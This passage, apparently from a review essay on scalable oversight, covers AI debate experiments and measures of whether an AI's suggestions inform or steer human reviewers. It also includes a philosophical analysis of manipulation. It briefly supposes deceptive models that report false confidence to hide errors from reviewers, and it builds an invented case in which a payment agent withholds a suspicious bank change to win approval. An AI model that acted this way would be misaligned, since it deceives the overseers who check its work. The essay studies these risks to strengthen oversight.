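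Jain and colleagues also tested opposed arguments by showing raters two full reports with opposite verdicts. Raters were slightly less accurate than those without help, and they did about as well as the unaided group whether the AI's own verdict was right or wrong. They may have ignored the reports, which together contained twice as much text as the next longest display. The fact-checker also had not been trained to argue for a side it had rejected. The opposed reports avoided over-reliance mainly because they had little effect, so this result is weak support for using them.

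### Debate against a single adviser

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed AI debate in 2018. Two AI systems argue for different answers over several rounds, and a person or a weaker AI decides which is right. Debate is meant to work because exposing a lie should be easier than defending one. Researchers usually compare it with a single adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time.

The first encouraging result came from human debaters. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), members of a university debating team argued about science-fiction stories that the judges could not read. The debaters could show the judges short passages. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing one adviser, even though the debates were shorter. About half of the judges' errors with a single adviser happened because the adviser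 had obscured the relevant evidence. Debate had no advantage when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters.

The benefit of AI advice returned with a later model. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 Turbo on similar stories. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with a single adviser and 60% with no help.

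In both studies the judges saw only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted, and they could tell which quotations were genuine. An honest debater could quote a passage that the opponent had left out, so much of debate's advantage could come from the extra evidence rather than the arguing. Later results are consistent with this. Reviewing the field, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) note in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that when debaters know nothing the judge doesn't, debate does not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

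The single adviser is also a weak baseline, because real AI systems are right much more than half the time on most tasks people use them for. We can work out how much this matters from the results that Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) report in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. They asked 68 people, half of them sceptical of mainstream views about COVID-19, to judge claims about the disease with help from GPT-4o. The participants' final accuracy was 70.1% after debates and 60.0% after hearing a single adviser.

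| Help from GPT-4o | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63% | 70% |
| Adviser arguing for the right answer | 62% | 84% |
| Adviser arguing for the wrong answer | 61% | 37% |

The last two rows follow from the session counts that Rahman and colleagues report. With an adviser that is right half the time, they average 60%. If people responded to the arguments in the same way, an adviser that was right about 70% of the time would do as well as the debate, and a more reliable one would do better. But people would probably trust an adviser more if they knew it was usually right, which would help them when it was right and hurt them when it was wrong.

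Debate still looks better for catching errors. When the adviser argued for the wrong answer, about half of the people who had started out right changed their minds. Far fewer people gave up a correct answer after a debate, particularly among those with mainstream views, who did so in 8.6% of all their debate sessions, compared with 22.9% of all their sessions with an adviser. Someone who only wants the highest average might choose a reliable adviser, but someone worried about the cases where the AI is wrong has reason to prefer debate.

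Recchia and colleagues point to a similar pattern in a 2024 study by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, in which weaker AI models were the judges and the adviser could choose which answer to defend. Overall, debate did not consistently beat this kind of adviser, but judges did better with debate when the stronger model had the wrong answer. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges and a leading model in which any method had beaten such an adviser.

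The newest human experiment, by Carro and colleagues, uses a much stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5. They chose scientific topics that most people know little about and recruited participants so that about half began with a wrong general belief, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser barely changed it (51.3% to 48.8%).

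These results are weaker evidence for debate than they first appear. The debate group started below 50%, the score expected from guessing between two answers, so anyone who merely became unsure of a wrong belief and then guessed would have raised the score. The percentages also imply groups of only about 92 and 80 people, so the nine-point gap between the final scores could easily be chance. The experiment shows that debate can make people less sure of wrong beliefs, but it is much less clear that debate beat the adviser.

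Debate did not reliably improve accuracy when AI models were the judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after it read the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. The accuracy of Gemma 3, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. This matters because developers would like to use AI judges to train other models at a scale that people could not manage.

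Some results from training are more encouraging. According to Carro and colleagues, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) gives the first evidence that training with debate makes models less likely to exploit flaws in an AI judge's scoring than ordinary training with AI feedback does. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies the same use of debate with a fairer comparison, in which the single adviser does not have to argue for false answers. Neither paper is mainly about helping a human reviewer, so they offer little guidance on what to show one.

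### Would stronger models change the results?

Most of these studies used models now several generations old, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The exact percentages will not carry over to newer models. It matters more whether the same parts of the advice would still help or mislead.

Whether raters are more accurate on average with the AI's reasoning and verdicts or with quotations depends on how often the AI is right. In the fact-checking experiment, raters who saw reasoning and verdicts did about 7 points better than raters who saw quotations when the AI was right, and about 19 points worse when it was wrong. If people kept responding this way, the two displays would produce equal average accuracy with an AI that was right about 74% of the time (0.74 × 7 ≈ 0.26 × 19). With a more accurate AI, reasoning and verdicts would produce better results on average. Jain and colleagues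 found that some other displays beat quotations on sentences where the AI was more confident.

A stronger model would raise reviewers' scores on any test that counts only correct decisions, but it would not make them better at noticing the model's mistakes. It might make them worse, since reviewers have little reason to doubt a model that is rarely wrong.

Routing by confidence should remain useful as long as people do better than the AI on some cases and the AI's confidence helps identify those cases. Either condition could fail. A stronger fact-checker may leave no group of sentences on which people do better. A model could also be confidently wrong, and those errors would never reach a person. A deceptive model could report high confidence to hide something from reviewers.

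People's own knowledge will probably also protect them less. In a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, people who could talk to a chatbot answered difficult questions better than either the chatbot alone or unaided people. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, people who went beyond a single exchange with the chatbot were less likely to be right. This suggests that people did well by answering when they knew the answer and deferring to the chatbot when they didn't, and that questioning it further helped little. That strategy stops working once the model knows everything the person knows.

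Cross-examination helped some participants in Recchia and colleagues' first study. In 72 conversations, people ended up with the right answer although the chatbot had initially been wrong. In 20 of these, the chatbot switched to the right answer and argued for it. In 40, people caught it contradicting itself, pieced together the answer from what it told them, or both. Catching contradictions is useful against GPT-3.5, but it would help little against a model whose mistakes are consistent, and even less against one that competently deceives its reviewer.

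Khan and colleagues tested persuasiveness directly, using AI judges. As they selected more persuasive arguments from a single adviser, judges became less accurate, because arguments for wrong answers improved more than arguments for right ones. In debates, the opposite happened. This is the best reason to expect debate to hold up better than a single adviser as AI systems improve, but the evidence comes from tests on stories, with quotations that judges could trust. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes a 2025 comparison in which debate succeeded more often than three other oversight games at a given gap in ability, but success rates fell in all four as the overseen system grew stronger.

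AI critics may also keep up with the models they criticise, at least for a while. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to fault. But the models were better at recognising a flawed answer than at explaining what was wrong with it, and this gap did not clearly shrink in larger models. An AI could therefore recognise a bad answer without giving the reviewer a reason they could check.

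It will also become harder to find out which displays work. All of these experiments needed questions with known answers, which trained people supplied for the fact-checking ones. Jain and colleagues expect such answers to become scarcer as AI overtakes the experts who provide them. Researchers can work around this for a time by inserting errors, as McAleese and colleagues did with bugs, but errors that people invent may differ from the ones a model makes.

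## How can one test whether a suggestion informed or steered?

A reviewer who changes an answer after seeing an AI's suggestion may have learnt something or may just have given in. A better score doesn't show which happened, because a reviewer can improve just by copying a more accurate AI. Suppose a reviewer is right 55% of the time and the AI is right 75% of the time. The reviewer gains 20 percentage points by adopting every answer the AI gives, but also repeats all its mistakes, so nobody is checking the AI. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), which discusses experiments on AI explanations, calls it "arguably naive" to believe that people provide meaningful oversight when explanations only induce blind trust.

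### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory separates two things that accuracy mixes together. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well a reviewer tells the AI's wrong outputs from its right ones. The criterion, written c, is how much evidence of an error the reviewer needs before rejecting an output. Both depend on H, the share of the AI's errors that the reviewer rejects, and F, the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer rejects. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

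d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The theory assumes that outputs vary in how suspicious they look to the reviewer, and that these impressions form two bell curves of equal width, one for right outputs and one for wrong ones. The reviewer rejects every output that looks more suspicious than some threshold. The distance between the centres of the two curves is d′, and c is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. A reviewer who rejects right and wrong outputs equally often has a d′ of 0, and one who is reluctant to reject has a high c.

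H and F must be calculated from the errors of the AI that makes the suggestion, or copying the AI will look like sensitivity. For example, a reviewer working alone might reject 55% of false claims and 45% of true ones, then start copying an AI that rejects 75% of false claims and 25% of true ones. The reviewer's d′ would rise from 0.25 to 1.35 if H and F were calculated from the truth of the claims, even though the reviewer would catch none of the AI's errors.

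In the following invented example, a reviewer checks 1,000 AI answers, 200 of which are wrong.

| Condition | H | F | d′ | c | Correct decisions | Errors passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.10 | 0.29 | 76.0% | 80 |
| With an AI verdict | 0.40 | 0.08 | 1.15 | 0.83 | 81.6% | 120 |
| With evidence | 0.72 | 0.15 | 1.62 | 0.23 | 82.4% | 56 |
| Accepting everything | 0 | 0 | – | – | 80.0% | 200 |

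The verdict and the evidence produce almost the same accuracy, but the reviewer passes more than twice as many errors with the verdict. The verdict mainly makes the reviewer less willing to reject answers. Its small gain in d′ could easily be due to chance, because the margin of error on a difference in d′ is about ±0.3 with this many answers, even if every judgement is independent. The gain from the evidence is well outside that margin.

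The reviewer could have reached the verdict's accuracy without help. With a d′ of 1.10, a reviewer who rejects only the most suspicious answers would catch about 24% of the errors, wrongly reject about 3% of the right answers, and judge 82% of all answers correctly. They would also let through about 150 errors.

A higher criterion can be the better choice. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) explains that the best criterion depends on how common errors are and how harmful each kind of mistake is. In the notation used here, the best c is ln(β)/d′, where β is the number of right outputs per wrong one, multiplied by the harm of a needless rejection and divided by the harm of a missed error. The example has four right answers for every wrong one. If both mistakes are equally harmful, β is 4 and the best c for the unaided reviewer is about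 1.27, so the verdict moved the reviewer in a useful direction. If a missed error is four times as harmful, the best c is 0, and the verdict moved the reviewer in the wrong direction. The verdict does more harm than good once a missed error is over 2.4 times as harmful as a needless rejection.

The best criterion can also change from case to case. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) calculates that an operator should report a problem more readily when an automated system has raised an alert and less readily when it hasn't. A shift in c with no gain in d′ is evidence of steering, but someone still has to weigh its consequences before calling it harmful.

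### What these measures reveal in experiments

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, found a pattern similar to that of the verdict in the example. They asked 240 people to judge whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from GPT-5.1 that was right for 75% of the cars. Some participants saw only the overall advice. Others also saw explanations, separate assessments based on the photographs and the specifications, or both.

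Accuracy was 61.8% with the plainest display and 66.9% with the fullest, both below the 75% that participants would have scored by accepting all the advice. With the fullest display, they accepted more of the right advice (77.4%, compared with 67.8%) but rejected less of the wrong advice (35.4%, compared with 43.8%). By the formulas above, d′ rose from 0.31 to 0.38, a difference that could easily be chance, and c rose from 0.31 to 0.56.

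Mishra and colleagues also tested a cue that carried no information. They chose the cars so that the AI was right equally often whether its two separate assessments agreed or not. Seeing the assessments agree still made participants accept more advice, both right and wrong, while seeing them disagree had no detectable effect. Their reaction was reasonable, because agreement is often informative in ordinary life and they could not know that it wasn't here. The cue still steered them, because it could not help them find the errors.

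The same arithmetic separates the displays in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, where quotations raised d′ from about 0.85 to 1.18 with little change in c, while reasoning and verdicts raised d′ only to about 0.95 and c from 0.13 to 0.60. (Group averages like these tend to understate d′ when people differ in how readily they reject.)

AI help can also inform people in legal work. Courts may grant a default judgment when a defendant does not respond, but someone has to check that the claim meets the legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), an assistant that pointed to citations improved reviewers' accuracy by 6% and cut the time per requirement by over a quarter. A larger share of their rejections were justified, and there was no evidence that they missed more defective cases. If the assistant had only made reviewers less willing to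 reject claims, they would probably have missed more defective cases.

Signal detection can also rule out a shift in response bias as the explanation for an improvement. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated* (2026) describes a training session with 50 AI-generated images and only seven real ones, which could have made analysts more likely to call any image fake. Their d′ (discrimination) rose by 0.36, while c (response bias) moved by a statistically insignificant 0.12.

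The sign of c depends on what a researcher counts as a hit. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed over 41,000 human judgements from 10 datasets and counted following correct advice as a hit. When people disagreed with an AI, they adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. These figures give a d′ of about 0.43 under either convention, but c is 0.63 under the paper's convention and −0.63 under the one used here. Both values of c indicate a bias towards rejecting advice. In these datasets, people lost more correct answers by rejecting correct advice than by following wrong advice.

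### Reversing, rewording or withholding a suggestion

A reversal test gives randomly chosen reviewers the opposite of the AI's suggestion. Suppose reviewers mark 70% of a set of payments as fraudulent when the AI's label is "suspicious", and 40% of the same payments when it is "normal". Because the labels were assigned at random, they carried no information about the payments, so the whole 30-point gap is due to steering.

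Rahman and colleagues came close to running a reversal test when they had a single adviser argue for the right answer in some sessions and the wrong one in others. People moved about as far towards the wrong answer as towards the right one, so the arguments did little to help them recognise which was right.

Reversal is risky in live work because it gives reviewers bad advice. A hospital could use it on old cases with known outcomes, but not on patients awaiting treatment. Reviewers may also notice that the AI has got worse and trust it less, which changes the behaviour under study. Evidence is harder to reverse than a label, because the tester has to invent evidence or leave out whatever contradicts the reversed suggestion. A reviewer who is misled by invented evidence might have made good use of genuine evidence.

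A rewording test keeps the facts the same and changes only their presentation, as in a split-ballot survey. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Accuracy* with five language models as overseers. Each model had to accept or reject restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the user's requirements. The researchers kept the recommendation and the evidence fixed but varied the account of how an AI had supposedly checked the recommendation. When the recommendation was wrong, the longest account included a false claim that the AI had verified the requirement the restaurant failed.

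The overseers caught 99.3% of the errors without any account and 100% with the longest. But in the most susceptible model, false rejections rose from 58% to 96% as the account became more detailed. The wording made that model more inclined to reject, while error detection stayed near its ceiling. Two Anthropic models barely reacted to the wording. All the overseers were AIs with the decisive evidence in front of them, so people, or overseers who can't see such evidence, might respond differently.

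Like a split ballot, a rewording test can't show which version is better. It can also miss a bias that both versions share. If both describe a deletion as "tidying up", comparing them will not reveal how the euphemism affects the overseer's decision.

A withholding test hides the suggestion in a random share of cases. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed such a test in real bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024). In every case, a formula recommended either cash bail or release without a deposit, but the judge saw the recommendation in only a random subset. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 75.5% of hearings where the judge saw it and 69.9% where the judge did not. Seeing the recommendation changed some decisions, but the researchers found no significant improvement in how well the decisions matched what arrestees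 would do if released without a deposit.

Judging these decisions is hard because nobody can observe what a person given cash bail would have done if released without it. The same problem arises whenever a reviewer's rejection stops an AI's action. Ben-Michael and colleagues address this by comparing the two randomly assigned groups. Suppose that, per 100 hearings, people released without a deposit commit three fewer crimes in the group with recommendations. The groups were alike to begin with, so about three more people who would have committed a crime if released without a deposit must have received cash bail in that group, though researchers can't identify them.

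Withholding some suggestions doesn't necessarily show how reviewers would work if the AI had never existed. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) proposes that judges may follow recommendations more readily the more often they see them. If so, a test that hides 10% of suggestions could give a different result from one that hides half. A reviewer who has relied on an AI for a year may also be out of practice at working without it, which would make the AI's help look more valuable than it would in a test with new reviewers.

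### Planted errors, and how many are enough

Calculating H requires knowing which outputs are wrong. In live work, an organisation can introduce errors into some outputs it knows to be correct, mix these with the rest, and count how many of the altered outputs the reviewers reject.

The catch rate alone isn't enough, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. The organisation also needs to measure F on outputs it has confirmed to be right. Asking reviewers for their reasons helps too. Chen and colleagues found that in 98% of the cases where an overseer rejected a wrong recommendation, the overseer had named the requirement it broke. Planting many errors may make reviewers more suspicious than they would be in normal work, and planting errors that are easy to spot will inflate the catch rate.

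If a reviewer catches every planted error, H is 1 and z(H) is infinite. The usual correction is to replace H with (catches + 0.5)/(errors + 1). *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) used this correction when measuring how well people could recognise AI teammates. The correction has a large effect in small tests. A reviewer who catches all of 20 planted errors gets a z(H) of 1.98, while one who catches all of 82 gets 2.51.

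Small tests also miss real changes. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of errors without a suggestion, and an organisation wants to know if a new display lowers this to 60%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting such a fall and accepts a 5% risk of reporting a difference, in either direction, when there is none. For two separate groups, the number of planted errors needed in each is

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

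Here p₁ is 0.80, p₂ is 0.60 and p̄, their average, is 0.70. The result is about 81.2, so each group needs 82 planted errors. A team that plants five errors a month under each display would need more than 16 months. To detect a fall from 80% to 70%, the team would need 294 planted errors per group.

The formula treats every judgement as independent, but judgements by the same person tend to be alike. To allow for this, Beck and colleagues multiplied the planned sample for their labelling experiment by an estimated "design effect" of 1.25. The same factor would raise 82 to 103. If only one or two people review, one can learn little about how anyone else would respond, even with hundreds of planted errors.

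### Measures of reliance

Many researchers measure reliance more directly, using weight of advice. This is the distance someone moves towards the AI's estimate, divided by the distance between that estimate and their own first one. A pathologist who starts at 40%, sees an AI's estimate of 70% and settles on 55% has given it a weight of 0.5. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that this shows how much people rely on an AI, but that it is harder to judge whether they should. If the true figure is 42%, moving towards the AI's estimate made the pathologist less accurate. The measure also can't be calculated when the AI's estimate matches the person's first one, so it misses people who stop looking because the AI has confirmed their mistake.

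For choices between answers, *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the agreement fraction as the share of final decisions that match the AI's, and the switch fraction as the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the AI's answer. Neither accounts for which answer was right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that tried to measure whether reliance was appropriate. Eight reported the agreement fraction, eight reported the switch fraction and 16 reported accuracy, often alongside other measures. Twenty of the 22 used laypeople or crowdworkers.

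Ten of the experiments reported relative AI reliance and nine reported relative self-reliance, two measures that Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the right answer when their first answer was wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often people keep their first answer when it was right and the AI was wrong. Both measures require people to answer before they see the advice, because otherwise researchers can't tell whether the AI misled someone or the person would have been wrong anyway.

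Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Half of them also saw which words had influenced the AI.

| Display | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Switched to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 29.6% | 71.9% | 28.1% |
| Advice and highlighted words | 38.9% | 69.5% | 30.5% |

The table shows that people without the highlighting switched almost as often when the advice was wrong as when it was right, so they were mostly reluctant to change their minds. It doesn't support the paper's interpretation of the 71.9% as a sign that these people were good at recognising wrong advice. The highlighting widened the gap between the two rates from about 1 point to 8, which suggests that it informed people somewhat, though the increase in relative AI reliance only just reached significance (p = 0.05).

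The two measures are therefore useful only when read together. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples were associated with higher relative AI reliance but lower relative self-reliance than explanations that highlighted features. One would expect this pattern if the examples made people more willing to follow any advice.

Like weight of advice, this pair leaves out cases where the AI agrees with the person's first answer. Answering first may also make people defend their view, as may have happened with the German dermatologists, so the results may not apply to reviewers who see the suggestion immediately.

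### Comparison with an ideal reviewer

An ideal reviewer would use Bayes' rule to weigh each opinion by its reliability. If the reviewer is right 55% of the time and the AI 75% of the time, with two possible answers and independent errors, the AI is right in about 71% of their disagreements. A reviewer who knows nothing else should therefore always accept the AI's answer. But a reviewer who is justifiably 90% sure of one answer has odds of 9 to 1 in its favour. The AI's disagreement divides those odds by three, leaving 3 to 1, so the ideal reviewer keeps the answer and is now 75% sure.

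Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, use such an ideal to separate the accuracy lost by following the AI too often or too rarely from the accuracy lost by following it on the wrong cases. For example, among 100 disagreements, the available information might imply a 90% chance that the AI is right in 50 cases and a 30% chance in the other 50. An ideal reviewer follows the AI only in the first 50 and gets 80 right on average. Someone who follows it in 60 cases chosen at random gets 52 right, while the best possible score for following it 60 times is 76. This person therefore loses 4 correct answers by following the AI too often and 24 by choosing the wrong cases.

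When Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment with law school admission questions, they found a similar imbalance. The original researchers had suspected that explanations caused over-reliance. Participants followed the AI more often than an ideal reviewer would have, but this reduced their accuracy very little. Most of the loss came from accepting its advice on the wrong questions. Urging them to be more sceptical would have improved their accuracy little unless it also helped them recognise which advice was wrong.

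The ideal reviewer's performance is hard to calculate when every case is different. A computer can treat each case as its own category and memorize the answers in the data, which makes the ideal reviewer look impossibly good. Guo and colleagues therefore also group similar cases to get a more cautious estimate.

A reviewer may not know how reliable the AI is, either. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) asked 377 Americans to estimate the probability that people in photographs were over 21, before and after seeing an AI's recommendation. Across 60,252 pairs of estimates, participants changed their estimates most, on average, when the AI contradicted something they had been almost sure of. By a simple Bayesian calculation, they should have changed them less in those cases than when they were unsure. If the AI is right 75% of the time and says a person is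 over 21, someone at 50% should move by 25 points, but someone at 5% should move by only about 9.

This isn't necessarily an error. As Kovach and colleagues explain, there is no single correct Bayesian answer when people don't know how the AI produces its recommendations. Someone might reasonably assume that the AI would contradict an obvious answer only for a good reason. The half of participants who learned the AI's accuracy showed the same pattern, but an overall accuracy figure doesn't show how reliable the AI is on the photographs that a particular person finds easy.

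### When there is no agreed right answer

Many reviewers decide questions such as whether a borderline post should stay on a website. If nobody can say which decision is right, testers can't plant errors or calculate either sensitivity or Schemmer and colleagues' measures. Withholding the suggestion can show that it changes decisions, as it did with the annotators who saw GPT-4's labels, but not whether it reminded reviewers of a relevant consideration or just pushed them toward an answer.

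Reversal and rewording tests are more useful here. In a reversal test, half of the reviewers might see "remove" and the other half "leave up" for the same posts. If the first group removes 70% and the second 45%, the suggestion alone changes the decision on one post in four. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier research in which AI advice influenced people's moral judgements even though the advice was inconsistent. Giving some people one recommendation and others the opposite is, in effect, a reversal test.

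Reversal does less harm if both answers are good. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), participants completed eight tasks with more than one equally good option. For one group, the AI recommended the other good option on two randomly chosen tasks, whatever the participant had picked. Someone who had already made a good choice neither gained nor lost by switching, so researchers can use such switches to measure the advice's influence.

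When a suggestion strongly affects reviewers' answers, they may be easily led, or they may find both answers acceptable and be willing to let the AI choose. Asking them beforehand how much they care about the difference would help to separate these explanations. A weak effect doesn't prove good judgement, since reviewers may stick to a poorly considered view whatever the AI suggests. Without a right answer for comparison, a reversal or rewording test can show that a suggestion changed people's answers, but not that it informed them.

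## When does influence on a reviewer become manipulation?

Tests like these can show that a suggestion steered reviewers, but not whether the cause was an honest design mistake or a deliberate trick. Calling an influence manipulative also criticises how or why someone exerted it. Most philosophers distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, which offers people reasons they can assess for themselves, and from coercion, which leaves them no reasonable alternative. They disagree about how to define manipulation, but an organisation that wants to forbid it has to know what to look for.

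An invented case makes the accounts easier to compare. A company uses an AI agent to prepare payments, and an employee must approve each one. The agent asks her to approve £48,000 for a supplier. It tells her, truthfully, that the invoice matches the order, that the warehouse has confirmed delivery, and that the company has paid this supplier eleven times before. The agent has also found that the supplier's bank details changed two days ago, which can be a sign of fraud, but it doesn't tell her.

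### Influence the reviewer can't see

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. On this view, a manipulator intentionally and covertly influences someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how that person decides. The influence is hidden if the person is unaware of it and could not easily find out. Lies fit this definition, and so can anchors and frames that involve no false statement.

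In the payment case, the employee knows that the agent is asking for approval, and she can see each fact it gives but not how it chose them. If she would have to search three other systems to learn about the bank details, the influence is clearly hidden. If the supplier's full history is one click away, it is less clear whether the influence is hidden, because "easily" could mean easy in principle or easy for someone with 60 more payments to check that morning.

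The main objection is that people often notice when they are being manipulated. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) repeats the philosopher Anne Barnhill's example of an estate agent who fills a house with the smell of fresh baking before a viewing. The buyers may know exactly why the house smells of baking and still find it more appealing. Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* includes another of Barnhill's examples, in which a father keeps telling his adult daughter that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she visits New York. His tactic is obvious, but she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip.

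Susser and colleagues reply that in such cases someone has usually tried and failed to hide the strategy. They argue that once we know about an influence, we can take it into account like any other, so a buyer who notices the smell can discount it.

This reply works less well when nobody tried to hide anything. Klenk also discusses a candidate for a promotion who openly tempts a rival, a recovering alcoholic, to start drinking again. And people can't always correct for an influence they know about. Raters in the fact-checking experiment knew that the AI's verdict could be wrong, but seeing its reasoning and verdicts still made them much less accurate when it was wrong.

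The definition also implies that disclosure ends manipulation too easily. Suppose the payment screen carried the line "This summary lists only reasons to approve." The influence would no longer be hidden, so it would no longer count as manipulation. The warning would help the employee by telling her to look elsewhere, but she still wouldn't know about the bank details and might be too busy to search for them. Klenk objects on related moral grounds that, if exposing manipulation is enough to end it, the burden falls on victims to spot it instead of on manipulators to stop.

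Some philosophers require only that the manipulator's aim be hidden. A payment agent that looks like a neutral adviser, but whose designers built it to get payments approved, would meet this condition. Open pressure would not, such as a teenager nagging for a new phone or an agent openly resubmitting a refused payment every ten minutes. The coding guidelines cover open pressure too, because they ban repeat queries meant to override an answer, whether or not the physician recognizes that purpose.

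### Faulty states of mind

A second group of accounts treats manipulation as a kind of trickery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) traces an influential version to a 1996 paper by Robert Noggle. On his account, beliefs should be true, attention should go to what matters, and emotions should suit the situation, and a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, attention or emotions fall short of these ideals.

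An agent could manipulate the employee without making a false statement, by drawing her attention to the delivery and the order history when it should be on the bank details. She may also come to believe, falsely, that the agent found nothing worrying.

Philosophers disagree about whose standard determines whether a state of mind is faulty. Suppose the programmer who designed the summary sincerely thought that changes of bank details were too common to mention. Some philosophers would call this a mistake rather than manipulation, because he wasn't trying to produce a state of mind that he considered faulty. Others ask whether the resulting state of mind is in fact faulty, and by that test he could be a manipulator despite his good faith.

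Pressure is a harder problem for this account because the teenager's parents may give in without holding a false belief or feeling an unsuitable emotion. Noggle argues in a 2025 book that manipulation works by inducing a mistake, and that people who give in to manipulative pressure make the mistake of acting against their own better judgement. This fits a reviewer who thinks "I ought to check this" and approves the fifth request just to be rid of it. It is less convincing for a reviewer whose manager complains about every refusal, because she may sensibly decide that blocking one doubtful payment isn't worth risking her job.

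### Getting around reason

People often say that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this would cover a subliminal message that changed someone's choice without any thought, but not the payment case, because the employee reads the facts, thinks about them and draws a conclusion.

A looser definition, which counts any influence that doesn't work through reasons as manipulation, includes too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a graphic warning about smoking may tell smokers nothing new, and that dressing smartly for an interview is weak evidence of what someone is like at work. Few people would call either manipulative. Klenk adds that we often accept what a credible source tells us without thinking it through. A reviewer who trusts a reliable AI fact-checker does the same, and it would be odd to conclude that every accurate verdict manipulates her.

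More recent versions describe manipulation as subverting reason. Massimo Renzo argues that a manipulator intentionally interferes with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that they do the wrong thing or do the right thing for the wrong reason. A manipulator may depend on the target's ability to reason. This fits the payment case, because the more carefully the employee reasons from the three facts, the more confident she becomes that she should approve.

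Renzo's account also covers lucky outcomes. Suppose the supplier had simply changed banks and the payment was sound. The employee made the right decision, but only because the agent hid the fact that should have made her pause. An organisation that judged its agent by the results of individual payments would not notice the problem until a payment went to a thief.

It is hard to say which reasons count. Given what she knew, the employee had good reason to approve. She also had good reason to refuse until someone had confirmed the new account, but that reason depended on facts she didn't have. Renzo's view seems to need this second kind of reason. But every reviewer lacks some relevant facts, and a colleague who fails to supply one has not necessarily manipulated her.

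### Indifference to the reviewer's reasons

Klenk proposes asking why someone chose a particular means of influence. It is manipulative if the influencer aimed at an effect and did not choose the means in order to reveal reasons to the other person. A manipulator need not want to mislead anyone. He uses whatever works and is indifferent to whether it helps the other person see what they have reason to do. (Klenk earlier called such influence "careless", but dropped the word because manipulators often plan with great care.)

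On this account, the agent manipulates the employee if it chose the three facts because they would win approval, even if they happened to be the most relevant ones. If it chose them because someone honestly thought a reviewer needed them, it would not be manipulating her, though the omission could be just as dangerous. Klenk suggests comparing a system's output with what it would have produced if it had aimed to reveal reasons. A summary written with that aim would surely have mentioned the bank details.

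The account correctly counts the smell of baking and the openly repeated request as manipulation, since neither is meant to reveal a reason. But it may be too broad. Someone who dresses smartly for an interview is also trying to make an impression, and Klenk himself uses this example to show that other definitions are too broad. He also concedes that his account might count all generative AI as manipulative, because such systems may have no concern for reasons. The term would then be useless for telling a good review screen from a bad one.

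Designers can't avoid influencing reviewers, because every summary leaves something out and every list has to start somewhere. But they can avoid choosing what to leave out by its effect on the approval rate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about "nudges", which are small changes to how choices appear, with the example of a crowded underground train. Passengers can't avoid bumping into one another, but that doesn't entitle one of them to shove a rival for a job out of the door on the way to the interview.

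### How true evidence can steer a rational judge

So far, the employee's mistake could be that she failed to ask what was missing. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that a person who makes no mistake can still be steered. A judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty. She wants to be right as often as possible, so she convicts when she thinks the probability of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor wants a conviction in every case. He decides how to investigate, including which tests to run and which questions to ask an expert, but the law requires him to report the full result truthfully.

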